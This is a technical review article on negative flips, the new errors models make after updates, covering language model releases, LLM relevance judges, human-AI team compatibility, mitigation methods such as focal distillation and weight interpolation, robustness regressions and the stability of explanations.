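Another experiment simulated software that reads printed characters. A quarter of the labels for a few similar-looking characters were wrong in the larger dataset, with "i" swapped for "l" and the letter "o" for the digit zero. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, but the new version misread 11% of the characters that the old one had read correctly. Accuracy fell from 89% to 10% on the digit zero and from 77% to 17% on the lower-case "l". It also fell from 79% to 21% on the capital "Z", although none of that letter's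 labels were wrong.

Srivastava and colleagues calculated how such an update would affect an accounting department that uses software to check receipts against a list of fake company names, such as "Nlke" with an "l" in place of the "i". If the software misreads any character, the fake name no longer matches the list. Assuming that errors on different characters are independent, the update raises the chance of missing "Nlke" from 55% to 86%. The old software was already poor at this job, but the accountants would have been better off keeping it. The researchers add that test cases may be rare in actual use, in which case getting some of them wrong may be acceptable in exchange for higher accuracy.

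### Successive releases of open language models

Sheng and Lu counted flips between released versions of language models. They compared Qwen2 with Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5 with Qwen3, Llama 3 with 3.1, Mistral 7B version 0.2 with 0.3, and Gemma 1.1 with Gemma 2. All are openly available, have 7 to 9 billion parameters and came out between December 2023 and April 2025. They ran each pair on six tests, for 30 comparisons in all. Accuracy rose in 29 of them, and negative flips occurred in all 30.

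| Test | Content | Change in accuracy (points) | Share of old successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple choice, many subjects | −0.6 to +14.2 | 25% to 29% |
| GPQA | Multiple choice, graduate-level science | +1.1 to +7.6 | 29% to 47% |
| GSM8K | School maths problems | +3.1 to +35.6 | 3% to 24% |
| MATH | Harder maths problems | +1.8 to +32.0 | 5% to 55% |
| HumanEval | Short programs | +1.2 to +18.3 | 10% to 25% |
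| MBPP | Short programs | +2.2 to +15.0 | 10% to 14% |

These rates look far worse than those for classifiers, partly because they are shares of only the cases that the old version got right. The highest, 55%, is for Mistral on MATH. The old version solved only 449 of up to 5,000 problems. The new one failed 248 of these, about 5% of all problems, but solved slightly more than 248 that the old one had missed. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3 got wrong 29% of the questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly, or 12% of all questions, but still had a net gain of 2.1 points.

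Lucky guesses also inflate some of the figures. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that guesses will get 25% right, and the old versions scored only 28% to 33%. Most of their correct answers could have been luck. If the next version guesses wrong on one of those questions, that counts as a negative flip, even though the model hasn't lost any ability. The school maths results are more informative because guessing rarely produces the right number. Qwen2.5 solved 1,196 of those problems, about 91%, and Qwen3 failed only 31 of the ones Qwen2.5 had solved.

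The code results rest on few cases. HumanEval has 164 problems, and each update broke between 10 and 17 of them. Sheng and Lu also switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode and had the models answer multiple-choice questions without writing out any reasoning. Today's leading models are much larger and usually reason before answering, so their rates may be quite different.

### Predicting which cases will break

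If developers could predict negative flips, they could send those cases to a person or back to the old version. A model's uncertainty only partly predicts them. Yan and colleagues found that negative flips between image classifiers tended to have high uncertainty, but so did many cases that never flipped. Srivastava and colleagues found that flips in the credit models were more common near 50% confidence, but that some occurred where one version had been highly confident. Those flips are probably the most harmful, because users don't check confident answers.

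In the credit experiments, cases that later broke between versions had also been less stable during training. They went from right in one pass through the data to wrong in the next about 1.5 times on average, compared with about 0.5 times for cases that both versions got right. Some cases thus seem to be unstable under any training, though a developer has to record the results of every pass to find them.

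Sheng and Lu tested a range of possible warning signs of negative flips in language models. They scored each sign by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen negative flip as riskier than a randomly chosen case that didn't flip, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On MMLU-Pro, the new version's low confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 on only the questions that the old version had answered correctly, but in practice nobody knows which questions those are. Over all questions, it scored 0.59 to 0.63, presumably because the new version is also unsure about many questions that both versions get wrong.

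Comparing the two versions often helped for harder maths and for code. One such measure is how much more probable the new version's answer is under the new version than under the old. Adding this measure to confidence improved the predictions on MATH by 0.06 to 0.08 for three of the five updates. On HumanEval, confidence alone scored 0.42 for the Gemma update, which is worse than chance, and adding the measure raised the score by about 0.2. But that result depends on 17 broken programs, and the same measure made predictions worse for the Mistral update.

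No single measure worked best for every task and update, and combining several rarely beat the best one. The old version's confidence predicted fairly well which answers an update would break on MMLU-Pro, with scores of 0.74 to 0.84, but it scored only 0.44 to 0.64 on HumanEval. Updates can therefore also break answers the old version was confident in. Sheng and Lu hypothesize that a multiple-choice answer depends on one decision, which confidence captures well, while a single mistake anywhere can make a fluent program fail.

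### Commercial models as relevance judges

People who build search engines need to know how relevant a passage is to a query, and they increasingly use language models to judge this instead of paying human assessors. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) tested whether these judgements stay reliable when the model is updated. They used two collections of query-passage pairs, from 2019 and 2020, that people had graded for relevance from 0 to 3. Successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama then graded the same pairs with the same prompts. A judgement counted as correct only if it matched the human grade exactly.

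With one prompt, UMBRELA, the judge gets some guidance on how to decide and then grades the passage directly. With the other, EXAM, a model first writes a set of questions for each query. The judge then scores how well the passage answers each question, and these scores determine the grade. Yu and colleagues had the oldest version in each family write the questions and reused them for all later versions.

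With the direct prompt, the update from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini had a negative flip rate of 28.0%, and the update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash had a rate of 2.3%. Yu and colleagues describe these rates as shares of the judgements that the older version got right, but their accuracy figures show that the rates must be shares of all pairs. GPT-4o Mini matched the human grade for 55.8% of pairs in the 2019 collection and 60.3% in the 2020 one, so losing 28% of its correct judgements would lower accuracy by at most 17 points. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy was 20.2 and 21.6 points lower. The Llama figures confirm that the rates are shares of all pairs. The negative flip rate was 6.7% for the update from Llama 3 to 3.1 and 21.8% for the reverse change. If both are shares of all pairs, the difference between them should reflect the gain in accuracy, and the difference of 15.1 points does lie between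 the gains on the two collections, 13.0 and 16.9 points.

Dividing by the older version's accuracy gives approximate conditional rates.

| Update | Prompt | Share of all pairs | Share of old successes (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | Direct | 28.0% | 48% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | Question-based | 11.5% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | Direct | 22.6% | 38% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Direct | 6.7% | 29% |
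| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | Direct | 4.8% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | Question-based | 11.5% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | Direct | 2.3% | 5% |

The correction makes GPT-5 Mini's result, already the worst, even worse, because the model lost almost half of its predecessor's correct judgements. It also changes the ranking of the updates. Llama 3.1 lost a much larger share of its predecessor's correct judgements than Gemini 3.5 Flash did. The two updates look almost equally safe when the rate covers all pairs, because Llama 3 had fewer correct judgements to lose.

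Yu and colleagues also warn against going back to an older, cheaper version, because downgrades turn more correct outputs into wrong ones than upgrades do. This must happen whenever the newer version is more accurate, because the two negative flip rates differ by exactly the gain in accuracy. The difference therefore adds no information beyond the accuracy figures.

The question-based prompt more than halved the damage from the GPT update but more than doubled the damage from the Gemini one. Yu and colleagues suggest that a chain of many small steps gives even a minor update more chances to change the result, while the fixed questions keep a model on track after a major one. They didn't test either explanation directly.

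The researchers asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to diagnose thousands of negative flips within the Gemini Flash family. With the direct prompt, it attributed 31% of them to the newer version giving too much weight to one keyword or detail. With the question-based prompt, the most common diagnosis was too strict a standard for relevance, at 33%. In another 18%, the newer version's written reasoning was sound but its final grade contradicted it. These percentages are rough because the researchers checked only 50 of the diagnoses by hand, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was itself one of the judges under study.

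### Prompts written for an older version

A developer could object that these comparisons are unfair because nobody adapted the prompts to the newer models. Other researchers had developed the direct prompt with an early GPT model, and the fixed questions always came from the oldest version in the family. GPT-5 Mini might judge relevance just as well with rewritten instructions.

On the 2019 collection, the update to GPT-5 Mini lowered exact agreement from 55.8% to 35.6% with the direct prompt but raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% with the question-based prompt. The correlation between the model's grades and the human grades, which measures how closely they rise and fall together, changed much less than exact agreement. With the direct prompt, it fell from 0.61 to 0.56 on the 2019 collection and from 0.550 to 0.544 on the 2020 collection. GPT-5 Mini may have ranked the passages almost as well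 as its predecessor while using the four grades differently. If so, a clearer description of each grade might recover much of the lost agreement, but Yu and colleagues didn't test this by adjusting the prompts.

Whether the comparison is fair depends on what it is meant to measure. It shows what happens to a company that changes the model's name in its software and leaves everything else alone, as many do. That company loses the judgements even if a better prompt would bring them back. The comparison can't show that the newer model is less capable. The objection to its fairness is weaker for Gemini, Qwen and Llama, since the direct prompt wasn't developed for their older versions either.

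### How many flips a rerun would produce

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so some answers would flip even without an update. If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p* on each run, the chance that it is right on the first run and wrong on the second is *p*(1 − *p*). This is zero for a question it always gets right, 9% if *p* is 0.9 and 25% if *p* is 0.5. The average over all questions is the negative flip rate expected from rerunning the same model, and an update's rate should be compared with this baseline rather than with zero.

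*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) measured this variation by having models answer each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times. To separate real changes from chance, the study used the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists use to check whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error would explain. Ten answers per question are enough to detect only fairly large changes. A rise from five correct answers to eight, for example, could easily be luck.

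After the update from Llama 3 to 3.1, 79% of the questions showed no reliable change, and after the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, 72% showed none. More than half of all questions were so easy or so hard for the models that the method had little room to detect a change. On the remaining questions, Llama did worse on 28% and better on 34%, while Qwen did worse on 39% and better on 47%. These figures imply that Llama got reliably worse on about 9% of all questions and Qwen on about 13%. Overall accuracy rose by only 1.6 points for Llama and 2.8 for Qwen.

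Many of the changes were large. For Qwen, the median change in the probability of a correct answer was 0.9, so at least half of the changed questions went from almost always right to almost always wrong or the reverse. Rerunning the same model would hardly ever produce changes that large. The models also got worse at different subjects, Llama at physics and Qwen at law.

Sheng and Lu had found similar totals for the same generations of Llama and Qwen on MMLU-Pro, with negative flips on 9% and 12% of all questions. They ran each version once with randomness switched off, which makes the result repeatable. The agreement may be partly a coincidence, because Cacioli found that single runs like these missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed and flagged 25% of those that hadn't. A single run may therefore give a reasonable estimate of how many answers an update breaks without reliably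 identifying them. This could also be one reason Sheng and Lu found flips so hard to predict.

Yu and colleagues switched off randomness as well, but a commercial service can still return different answers because of how it processes requests. They ran the Gemini models three times on the 2019 collection, and accuracy had a standard deviation of less than 0.1 points. This suggests that overall accuracy is stable, but individual judgements can change in both directions and cancel out. In a collection of 10,000 pairs, random changes could make 1% of judgements wrong and correct another 1% on every rerun, and accuracy would still have a standard deviation of only about 0.1 points. Some of the 2.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash could therefore be noise, but noise can't explain the 28.0% for GPT-5 Mini, because a rerun doesn't lower accuracy by 20 points.

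### When people have learned to trust the old version

Counting flips treats every broken case as equally bad, but the harm depends on whether anyone relied on the old answer. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied this in an experiment where people made decisions with advice from an AI system. Such users learn when to trust the system and when to overrule it, like the hypothetical doctor with the elderly patients. Bansal and colleagues found that an update could make the system more accurate but the team's decisions worse.

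Suppose a system is right on 80 of 100 cases, and its user has learned to recognise the other 20 and handles them correctly without it. Together they get all 100 right. An update then fixes all 20 errors but introduces errors on 10 of the other 80 cases, so the system's accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. But the user still handles the same 20 cases alone and accepts the system's advice on the other 80, so together they now get only 90 right.

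Bansal and colleagues measure this risk with a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. It equals 1 minus the conditional negative flip rate. In the example, it is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. The retrained credit models would score 94.5%, the character reader 89%, and GPT-5 Mini with the direct prompt only about 52%. Bansal and colleagues tested ordinary training methods on three high-stakes classification tasks and found that the updates were not compatible.

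A low score doesn't always mean the team will do worse. If users could not recognise a pattern in the old version's errors, they never knew which answers to trust, so a more accurate version is better. Users can also learn the new version's weaknesses, but they have to make or notice some mistakes first, and another update may arrive before they have finished learning.

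## Methods for updating without new errors

Users would have less to relearn if each update kept the old version's right answers. Ordinary training does not encourage this, because it compares the new model's answers with the correct labels and not with the old model's answers. Developers can use the old model in training the new one, combine the two versions' weights afterwards, or keep both versions and choose between their answers.

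### Training the new model to match the old one

A developer could give more weight in training to examples that the old model got right. Yan and colleagues tried this when they retrained the image classifier ResNet-18, and negative flips fell only from 6.4% to 5.7% of all cases. On photographs of plants and animals, negative flips rose from 7.8% to 11.1%. The extra weight gives the new model no information about how the old one told the labels apart.

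Distillation does provide that information, because it trains the new model to reproduce the old one's outputs. In the version that *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* describes, the target for each training example is a mixture:

target = (1 − *w*) × correct label + *w* × old model's probabilities.

Suppose the old model gives a photograph of a dog a 90% probability of being a cat and a 10% probability of being a dog. If *w*, the weight on the old model's prediction, is 0.5, the training target is 55% dog and 45% cat. If *w* is 0.6, the target is 46% dog and 54% cat, so the new model learns the old mistake. Ordinary distillation treats the old model's right and wrong answers alike, so increasing *w* to protect the right answers also preserves more of the errors.

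Yan and colleagues therefore developed focal distillation, which concentrates on the old successes. Training minimises

*L* + Σ [α + β × 1(old model right)] × ½‖new scores − old scores‖².

*L* is the usual loss, which is low when the model gives the correct label a high probability. The sum runs over the training examples. The scores are the raw numbers a model assigns to each label before turning them into probabilities. The term 1(old model right) equals 1 if the old model got the example right and 0 otherwise. With α = 1 and β = 5, the formula penalizes the same difference from the old scores six times as heavily when the old model got the example right as when it got it wrong. With β = 0, the formula becomes ordinary distillation.

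The table shows results for retraining ResNet-18, whose old version was 69.8% accurate. The positive flip rates follow from the accuracies and the negative flip rates.

| Method | New accuracy | Negative flips, share of all cases | Positive flips, share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.7% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Ordinary distillation (α = 1, β = 0) | 68.9% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Distillation on old successes only (α = 0, β = 1) | 68.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
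| Focal distillation (α = 1, β = 5) | 69.5% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Focal distillation (α = 1, β = 20) | 66.5% | 6.9% | 3.6% |

Focal distillation with β = 5 prevented more than 60% of the negative flips and reduced accuracy by only 0.2 points. Ignoring the old model's failures was much less effective. Yan and colleagues explain that the new model needs the old model's outputs on all examples to learn how it behaves. Setting β to 20 gave worse results than no treatment.

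The method also prevented about two-thirds of the positive flips, so the new model was largely a closer copy of the old one, including its errors. Some of the benefit may come from stronger imitation, because β = 5 raises the total weight on the old model's scores as well as shifting it towards examples the old model got right. Yan and colleagues didn't report results for ordinary distillation with a similarly high weight, which would have separated the two effects.

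Copying old errors does no harm when neither version is better, but it matters when an update is supposed to bring a large improvement. In another experiment, the group replaced ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 and also increased the training data. Ordinary training raised accuracy by 11.5 points, while focal distillation raised it by only 7.8 but reduced negative flips from 3.6% to 2.4% of all cases. Focal distillation prevented new errors in about 1% of cases but left uncorrected nearly 5% that ordinary training would have fixed. When only the network changed, focal distillation reduced negative flips from 4.9% to 2.9% and lowered the new model's accuracy by only 0.7 points.

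### Averaging several models

An ensemble is a group of separately trained models whose scores are averaged to produce one answer. Yan and colleagues trained 16 copies of ResNet-18 as the old version and another 16 as the new one. Only 1.7% of cases went from right to wrong, although the new ensemble was trained without using the old one.

Averaging the scores of several models reduces negative flips, in which the old model is right and its replacement is wrong, because it cancels much of the random variation from training. Suppose the correct label leads its closest rival by 1 point on average in one case and trails it by 1 point in another, and this margin varies between models with a standard deviation of 2 points. A single model gets the first case right 69% of the time and the second 31%, and the probability of a negative flip is 21% in each. Averaging 16 models cuts the standard deviation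 to half a point. The ensemble gets the first case right 98% of the time and the second 2%, and the probability of a negative flip falls to about 2% in each. Average accuracy over the two cases is still 50%, but an ensemble and its replacement are much more likely to make the same errors.

Real ensembles are usually more accurate as well. Yan and colleagues' ensembles were about 74% accurate, compared with 70% for a single ResNet-18. As they added models, accuracy soon levelled off but negative flips kept falling, and they suggested that flips might eventually reach zero. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity* found a limit to this reduction on FairFace, a collection of labelled photographs of faces. An update caused new errors in 12.5% of cases with single models, 5.5% with ensembles of seven and 5.0% with ensembles of 17. The new models in that study had more training data than the old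 ones, whereas Yan and colleagues trained old and new models on the same data. This may explain the limit, because averaging can remove differences due to chance but probably can't remove those due to new data.

An ensemble of 16 models needs roughly 16 times as much computing for each answer, which Yan and colleagues consider impractical for large systems. The full benefit also requires the old version to be an ensemble, so a company that already runs a single model can't get it at its next update.

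### Mixing old and new weights

Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, combined the old and new versions into a single model that costs no more to run than either. They fine-tuned the old model on the old and new data together, then mixed each weight in the result with the corresponding weight in the old model:

mixed weight = *m* × old weight + (1 − *m*) × new weight.

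If a weight was 3 in the old model and 1 in the new one, it becomes 1.5 when *m* is 0.25. At *m* = 1 the result is the old model, with no negative flips and no improvement. As *m* falls, negative flips rise steadily, but accuracy reaches the new model's level before *m* gets to 0. The best mixture uses a value of *m* low enough to gain most of the improvement but high enough to avoid many of the new errors.

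The group tested this with RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on three tasks where they added training data. They compared the results with those from fine-tuning the original pre-trained model again on all the data.

| Task | Old accuracy | Retrained: accuracy | Retrained: negative flips | Mixed: accuracy | Mixed: negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to a voice assistant | 81.8% | 83.4% | 3.3% | 83.4% | 1.4% |
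| Questions to a bank | 82.8% | 86.2% | 3.0% | 85.5% | 0.8% |
| Topics of news articles | 85.0% | 88.0% | 3.4% | 88.0% | 1.5% |

Some of the gain came from starting at the old model's weights, before any mixing. For the bank's questions, that alone cut negative flips from 3.0% to 1.6%. Ordinary distillation from the same starting point did about as well as mixing on the voice and news tasks, with 1.5% and 1.7%. Mixing has the practical advantage that a team can change *m* in a finished model, for example after complaints about new errors, whereas it would have to retrain a distilled model. The updates used at most 1,500 training examples, and the method may behave differently on larger ones.

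Mixing fails if knowledge is arranged differently in the two networks. A network's units can be in any order, so averaging weight by weight may combine units that do unrelated jobs. When Schumann and colleagues mixed the old model with one they had fine-tuned separately from the pre-trained weights, accuracy dropped sharply for mixtures between the two. The separately trained model's weights were three times as far from the old model's.

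Mixing also helps less when the new version must learn new categories. The old weights contain nothing about those categories, so the model's accuracy on them soon drops to zero once the old weights dominate the mixture. When the update added a fourth topic to the three in the news task, mixing didn't reduce negative flips (3.6%, compared with 3.5% for retraining). It did reduce them when the other two tasks gained new categories, but it lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 0.7 points.

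Averaging weights can also replace an ensemble. The researchers fine-tuned the old model 16 times, averaged the 16 sets of weights and mixed the result with the old weights. On the three tasks with added data, negative flips fell to between 0.6% and 0.9%. This method requires training 16 models but running only one to handle users' requests.

### Requiring more evidence before changing an answer

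Some companies store a model's answers, such as labels for millions of photographs, and revise them when a better model appears. Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates*, proposed changing a stored label only when the evidence for the new one is strong enough. Their method treats each model's answer as evidence, weighted by how accurate that model is on each label. It replaces the stored label if

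probability of the new label / probability of the stored label > *c*,

where *c* is the harm of a negative flip divided by the benefit of a positive flip.

Suppose ten labels are equally likely at first, and models spread their errors evenly over the wrong ones. A model that is 80% accurate labels a photograph "cat", and a later one that is 90% accurate labels it "dog". The odds in favour of "dog" over "cat" are (0.9/0.1) ÷ (0.8/0.2), or 2.25 to 1. Someone who thinks a negative flip does ten times as much harm as a positive flip does good would set *c* to 10 and keep "cat". If a third model, also 90% accurate, says "dog", the odds rise to about 182 to 1 and the label changes to "dog".

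Träuble and colleagues simulated 16 updates on 25,000 ImageNet photographs, using a sequence of image classifiers that began with AlexNet. Always accepting the newest model's label gave a final accuracy of 79.2% but caused 24,214 negative flips, almost one per photograph. A simple majority vote among all the models so far caused 7,352 negative flips and reached 78.9%. The stricter rule, with *c* = 10, caused 2,112 and reached 77.0%. The vote prevented about 70% of the flips while losing only 0.3 points of accuracy, and the stricter rule lost another 1.9 points to prevent most of the rest.

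The calculation assumes that the models' errors are independent given the true label. Their errors actually overlap, so agreement among several models is weaker evidence than the formula implies. The rule worked better when each new model re-examined only the most uncertain photographs. With *c* = 10, this restriction reduced negative flips to 1,517 and raised final accuracy to 77.9%. The researchers attribute the improvement to errors in the estimated probabilities.

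### Running both versions

A service that answers new requests can also keep the old model and choose which version to use for each request. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity* tested a rule that accepts the new model's answer only if the new model is more confident than the old one and was also more confident in that answer, on average, during training. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, this reduced negative flips to 2.0% of cases, compared with 6.4% for ordinary retraining, 4.4% for distillation and 2.2% for ensembles. A small additional network that learned to combine the two models' outputs, with distillation from the old one, reduced the rate to 0.6%.

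Both approaches roughly double the computing needed for each answer. The experiments covered only one update. At the next update, a team would have to run three models or drop the oldest and risk losing the answers it preserved.

Sheng and Lu tested a similar fallback for language models. They ranked problems by the risk of a negative flip and sent the riskiest 10% to the old model. They estimated this risk mainly from how differently the two versions rated the same answer. They reported three cases in detail, and the problem counts below are approximate, calculated from their percentages.

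| Update | Task | Negative flips repaired | Correct new answers lost | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to 2.5 | School maths | 12 of 45 | 16 | −0.3 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Short programs (MBPP) | 8 of 26 | 8 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | Short programs (HumanEval) | 5 of 17 | 2 | +1.8 |

Only the Gemma update gave a clear net gain, and that gain was about three programs out of 164. Sheng and Lu chose the warning signs after seeing which worked, so a team using the method on a new update should expect a smaller gain. The new model's low confidence was the better warning sign for the Qwen update, where it caught 18 of the 45 flips, but it caught none for the Gemma update.

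The successful fallback used the old model's answers for only 10% of requests, but it had to run the old model on every problem. Its warning sign came from comparing how the two versions rated the old model's answer, so the system needed that answer before it could decide which version to use.

### Forgetting during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can damage abilities that have little to do with the new training data, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Schumann and colleagues could largely avoid it by training on the old and new data together. Someone who fine-tunes a large language model released by another company usually can't do this, because the original training data are unavailable or too large.

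Elastic weight consolidation, an established remedy, penalises changes to the weights that matter most to the old model's answers. In Schumann and colleagues' experiments with added data, it reduced negative flips to between 1.2% and 1.6%, but training took almost twice as long. For language models, Jessica Echterhoff and colleagues instead trained a compatibility adapter in *MUSCLE* (2024). This relatively small component makes the new version's behaviour more consistent with the old one's, but unlike Sheng and Lu's fallback, it requires further training.

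The type of training also affects how much a model forgets. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example answers, often written by people or by another model. In on-policy reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and learns from the rewards they receive. *RL's Razor* (Idan Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) and *Retaining by Doing* (Howard Chen and colleagues, 2025) both found that on-policy reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

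A simple example shows why this could happen. Suppose a model solves half of a set of equations correctly by factoring, and almost never uses the quadratic formula. Reinforcement learning rewards the successful attempts, so the model factors correctly more often. Supervised fine-tuning on answers that all use the formula has to make a rare method common, which requires a larger change in the model's behaviour and may disturb other skills.

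The two studies disagree about whether the size of that change predicts how much a model forgets. The forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the change by averaging, over the old model's outputs, the logarithm of each output's old probability divided by its new one. If the old model gives each of two answers a probability of 50%, a shift to 60% and 40% has a divergence of 0.02, while a shift to 90% and 10% has one of 0.51. According to Sheng and Lu's summary, Shenfeld and colleagues found the divergence to be a strong and consistent predictor of forgetting, while Chen and colleagues found it to be a limited and inconsistent one.

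If Shenfeld and colleagues are right, a developer could monitor the divergence during fine-tuning and stop before it gets too large, but if Chen and colleagues are right, the developer has to retest the old abilities directly. Retesting seems safer while the question is open. Both studies measured overall forgetting in controlled fine-tuning experiments. In Sheng and Lu's tests of real releases, related measures did not consistently predict individual failures.

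### Flips within a single training run

A network's answers keep changing while it trains, so even a method that matches the old model perfectly at one moment may not preserve the old model's answers. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity* cites an earlier finding that, once a network has learned CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, it keeps classifying only about 15,000 of them correctly. It gets each of the others wrong again at least once in a later epoch (a pass through the training data).

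One reason for negative flips is that a change to the weights that reduces the average error can increase the error on particular examples. The researchers tested how much this matters by training a small network on 1,000 photographs of house numbers. At each step they chose the change closest to the usual one that would not, to a first approximation, increase the loss on any example. This eliminated many, but not all, of the negative flips late in training, even though the network eventually got every training example right.

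Some flips remain because a model can become more confident in the correct label and still switch to a wrong one. Suppose it gives three labels probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, and the first is correct. After another step, the probabilities are 42%, 50% and 8%. The usual loss has fallen, because it depends only on the probability of the correct label, but the answer is now wrong. The correct label's margin, which is its probability minus the highest probability among the other labels, has fallen from 5 percentage points to −8. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2026), by Simone Ricci and colleagues, tries to keep the old model's margins when training the new one.

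### Regression of robustness

An update can preserve every correct answer and still make a model more vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. Suppose a security program flags a file as malware if a certain measurement exceeds 0.50, and an attacker can change that measurement by up to 0.10. If a malicious file measures 0.70, the attacker can only lower it to 0.60, so the program still catches it. If an update moves the threshold to 0.62, the program still flags the original file, so an ordinary test shows no negative flip, but the attacker can now evade detection by lowering the measurement to 0.60.

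*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training* defines a robustness negative flip as a case where an attack search finds no successful alteration against the old model but finds one against the new model. It reports such flips even when the new image classifier was more robust overall. In these cases, the new model very rarely failed on the unaltered image as well, so a team that checks only for ordinary negative flips would miss almost all of these regressions.

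The paper's remedy builds on adversarial training, which searches for the most damaging permitted alteration of each training example and trains the model to handle it. The researchers start with an already trained model that is more robust than the old one. They fine-tune it to answer the altered examples correctly while keeping its scores close to their original values. Where the old model answered an altered example correctly, they also train the new model to match the old model's scores.

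They report that this reduced both ordinary and robustness negative flips and worked better than competing methods, including a direct combination of focal distillation and adversarial training. They also prove that such a constraint doesn't slow the usual rate of learning, at which four times as many examples roughly halve the estimation error. The method protects only against the kinds and sizes of alteration that developers include in training, so developers still have to anticipate how someone will attack the model.

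## What happens to explanations when a model is updated

An update can preserve every answer and still change the reasons for them, as in the two-input model whose weights changed from 3 and 1 to 1 and 3. Researchers measure such changes by comparing a model's explanations before and after an update. These changes matter most to people who act on an explanation, such as a loan applicant who spends a year raising her income because low income was the explanation for her rejection by a bank's model.

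### Feature attributions before and after retraining

In *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023) trained small neural networks on three datasets. These contained health and economic figures for countries, the finances of loan applicants, and personal details for predicting whether someone earns over $50,000. To imitate an update, they added random noise to the training data and trained again. For the country data, they also trained an old version of the model on figures from before 2012 and a new version on the full dataset.

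Their basic attribution is the gradient, which is how quickly the output changes with each input. They measured stability as the distance between the old and new gradients for the same case. Suppose the gradient is 0.4 for an applicant's income and −0.3 for her debts, and an update changes both values to 0.1. The differences are 0.3 and 0.4, so the distance is √(0.3² + 0.4²), or 0.5.

The group derived two limits on how far attributions can move:

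change in parameters ≤ √(*L* × *d* / γ) + *C*

average change in attributions ≤ *S* × change in parameters.

Here *d* is the distance between the old and new training data, *L* is how sharply the old model responds to its inputs, and *C* is a small constant. Weight decay, γ, is a penalty on large weights during training, which pulls all solutions towards zero and so towards each other. Quadrupling it halves the first term. *S* is how sensitive the gradients are to the weights, which depends partly on curvature. A ReLU, a common type of unit, outputs zero for negative inputs and rises in a straight line for positive ones, so it has a corner at zero. Near the corner, a tiny change in the weights can move a case from the flat side to the sloping side, which makes its gradient jump. A softplus unit rounds off the corner, so the gradient changes gradually.

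The proofs assume a simplified loss and, for *S*, a network with one hidden layer. Meyer and colleagues use them to predict which choices help, not to calculate exact amounts. The predictions about curvature were right on the country data.

| Update | Type of unit | Change in parameters | Change in attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | ReLU | 1.53 | 0.122 |
| Fine-tuning | Softplus | 1.23 | 0.070 |
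| Retraining from scratch | ReLU | 3.50 | 0.150 |
| Retraining from scratch | Softplus | 1.97 | 0.076 |

With ReLU units, retraining moved the parameters more than twice as far as fine-tuning, but it changed the attributions by only about a quarter more. Meyer and colleagues suggest that the retrained networks behaved alike on cases like those in the test set, even though their weights differed. The comparison is imperfect because the networks in the fine-tuning experiments trained for longer. The retrained networks started from the same random weights as the original ones, so a team that picks new starting weights can expect larger changes.

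Weight decay had an even larger effect. In the retraining experiment, raising γ from 0.001 to 0.01 reduced the change in attributions from 0.150 to 0.003, while the change in parameters fell only by about half. Part of this fifty-fold reduction may be an artefact, because weight decay tends to make a network's output less sensitive to its inputs, which shrinks the gradients and therefore the distance between them. A model whose output did not depend on its inputs would have perfectly stable gradients of zero. However, the group compared models of similar accuracy, and weight decay also made the ranking of the inputs more stable, which shrinking all the scores equally would not do.

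Rankings matter more to applicants, who usually see a short list of main reasons. The next table compares the five highest-scoring inputs before and after retraining on slightly noisy loan data. The last column gives the share of cases in which both lists had the same five inputs and each input pushed the output in the same direction both times.

| Method | Average share of the top five kept | Same top five |
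|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 55% | 1% |
| LIME | 66% | 7% |
| SHAP | 70% | 9% |
| SmoothGrad | 94% | 90% |

LIME fits a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs around the case. SHAP divides the output among the inputs according to what each adds in different combinations. SmoothGrad averages the model's gradients over many slightly altered copies of the case. It was by far the most stable method, but averaging can hide real differences between two models. Guided Backpropagation was also stable, even when random numbers replaced the learned weights.

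Meyer and colleagues advise developers to fine-tune rather than retrain, to use smooth units, and to apply as much weight decay as they can without losing accuracy. Lower learning rates, larger batches and fewer passes through the data also kept explanations more stable. The group tested only tabular data, not images or text.

Because of underspecification, explanations can also differ between models trained on the same data. In *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (2022), Marc-Etienne Brunet and colleagues compared SHAP explanations from risk-assessment models that were about equally accurate. The models could give inconsistent and even contradictory explanations for the same person. Explanations did not reliably differ where predictions did, so a team can't rely on changed predictions to find the affected cases.

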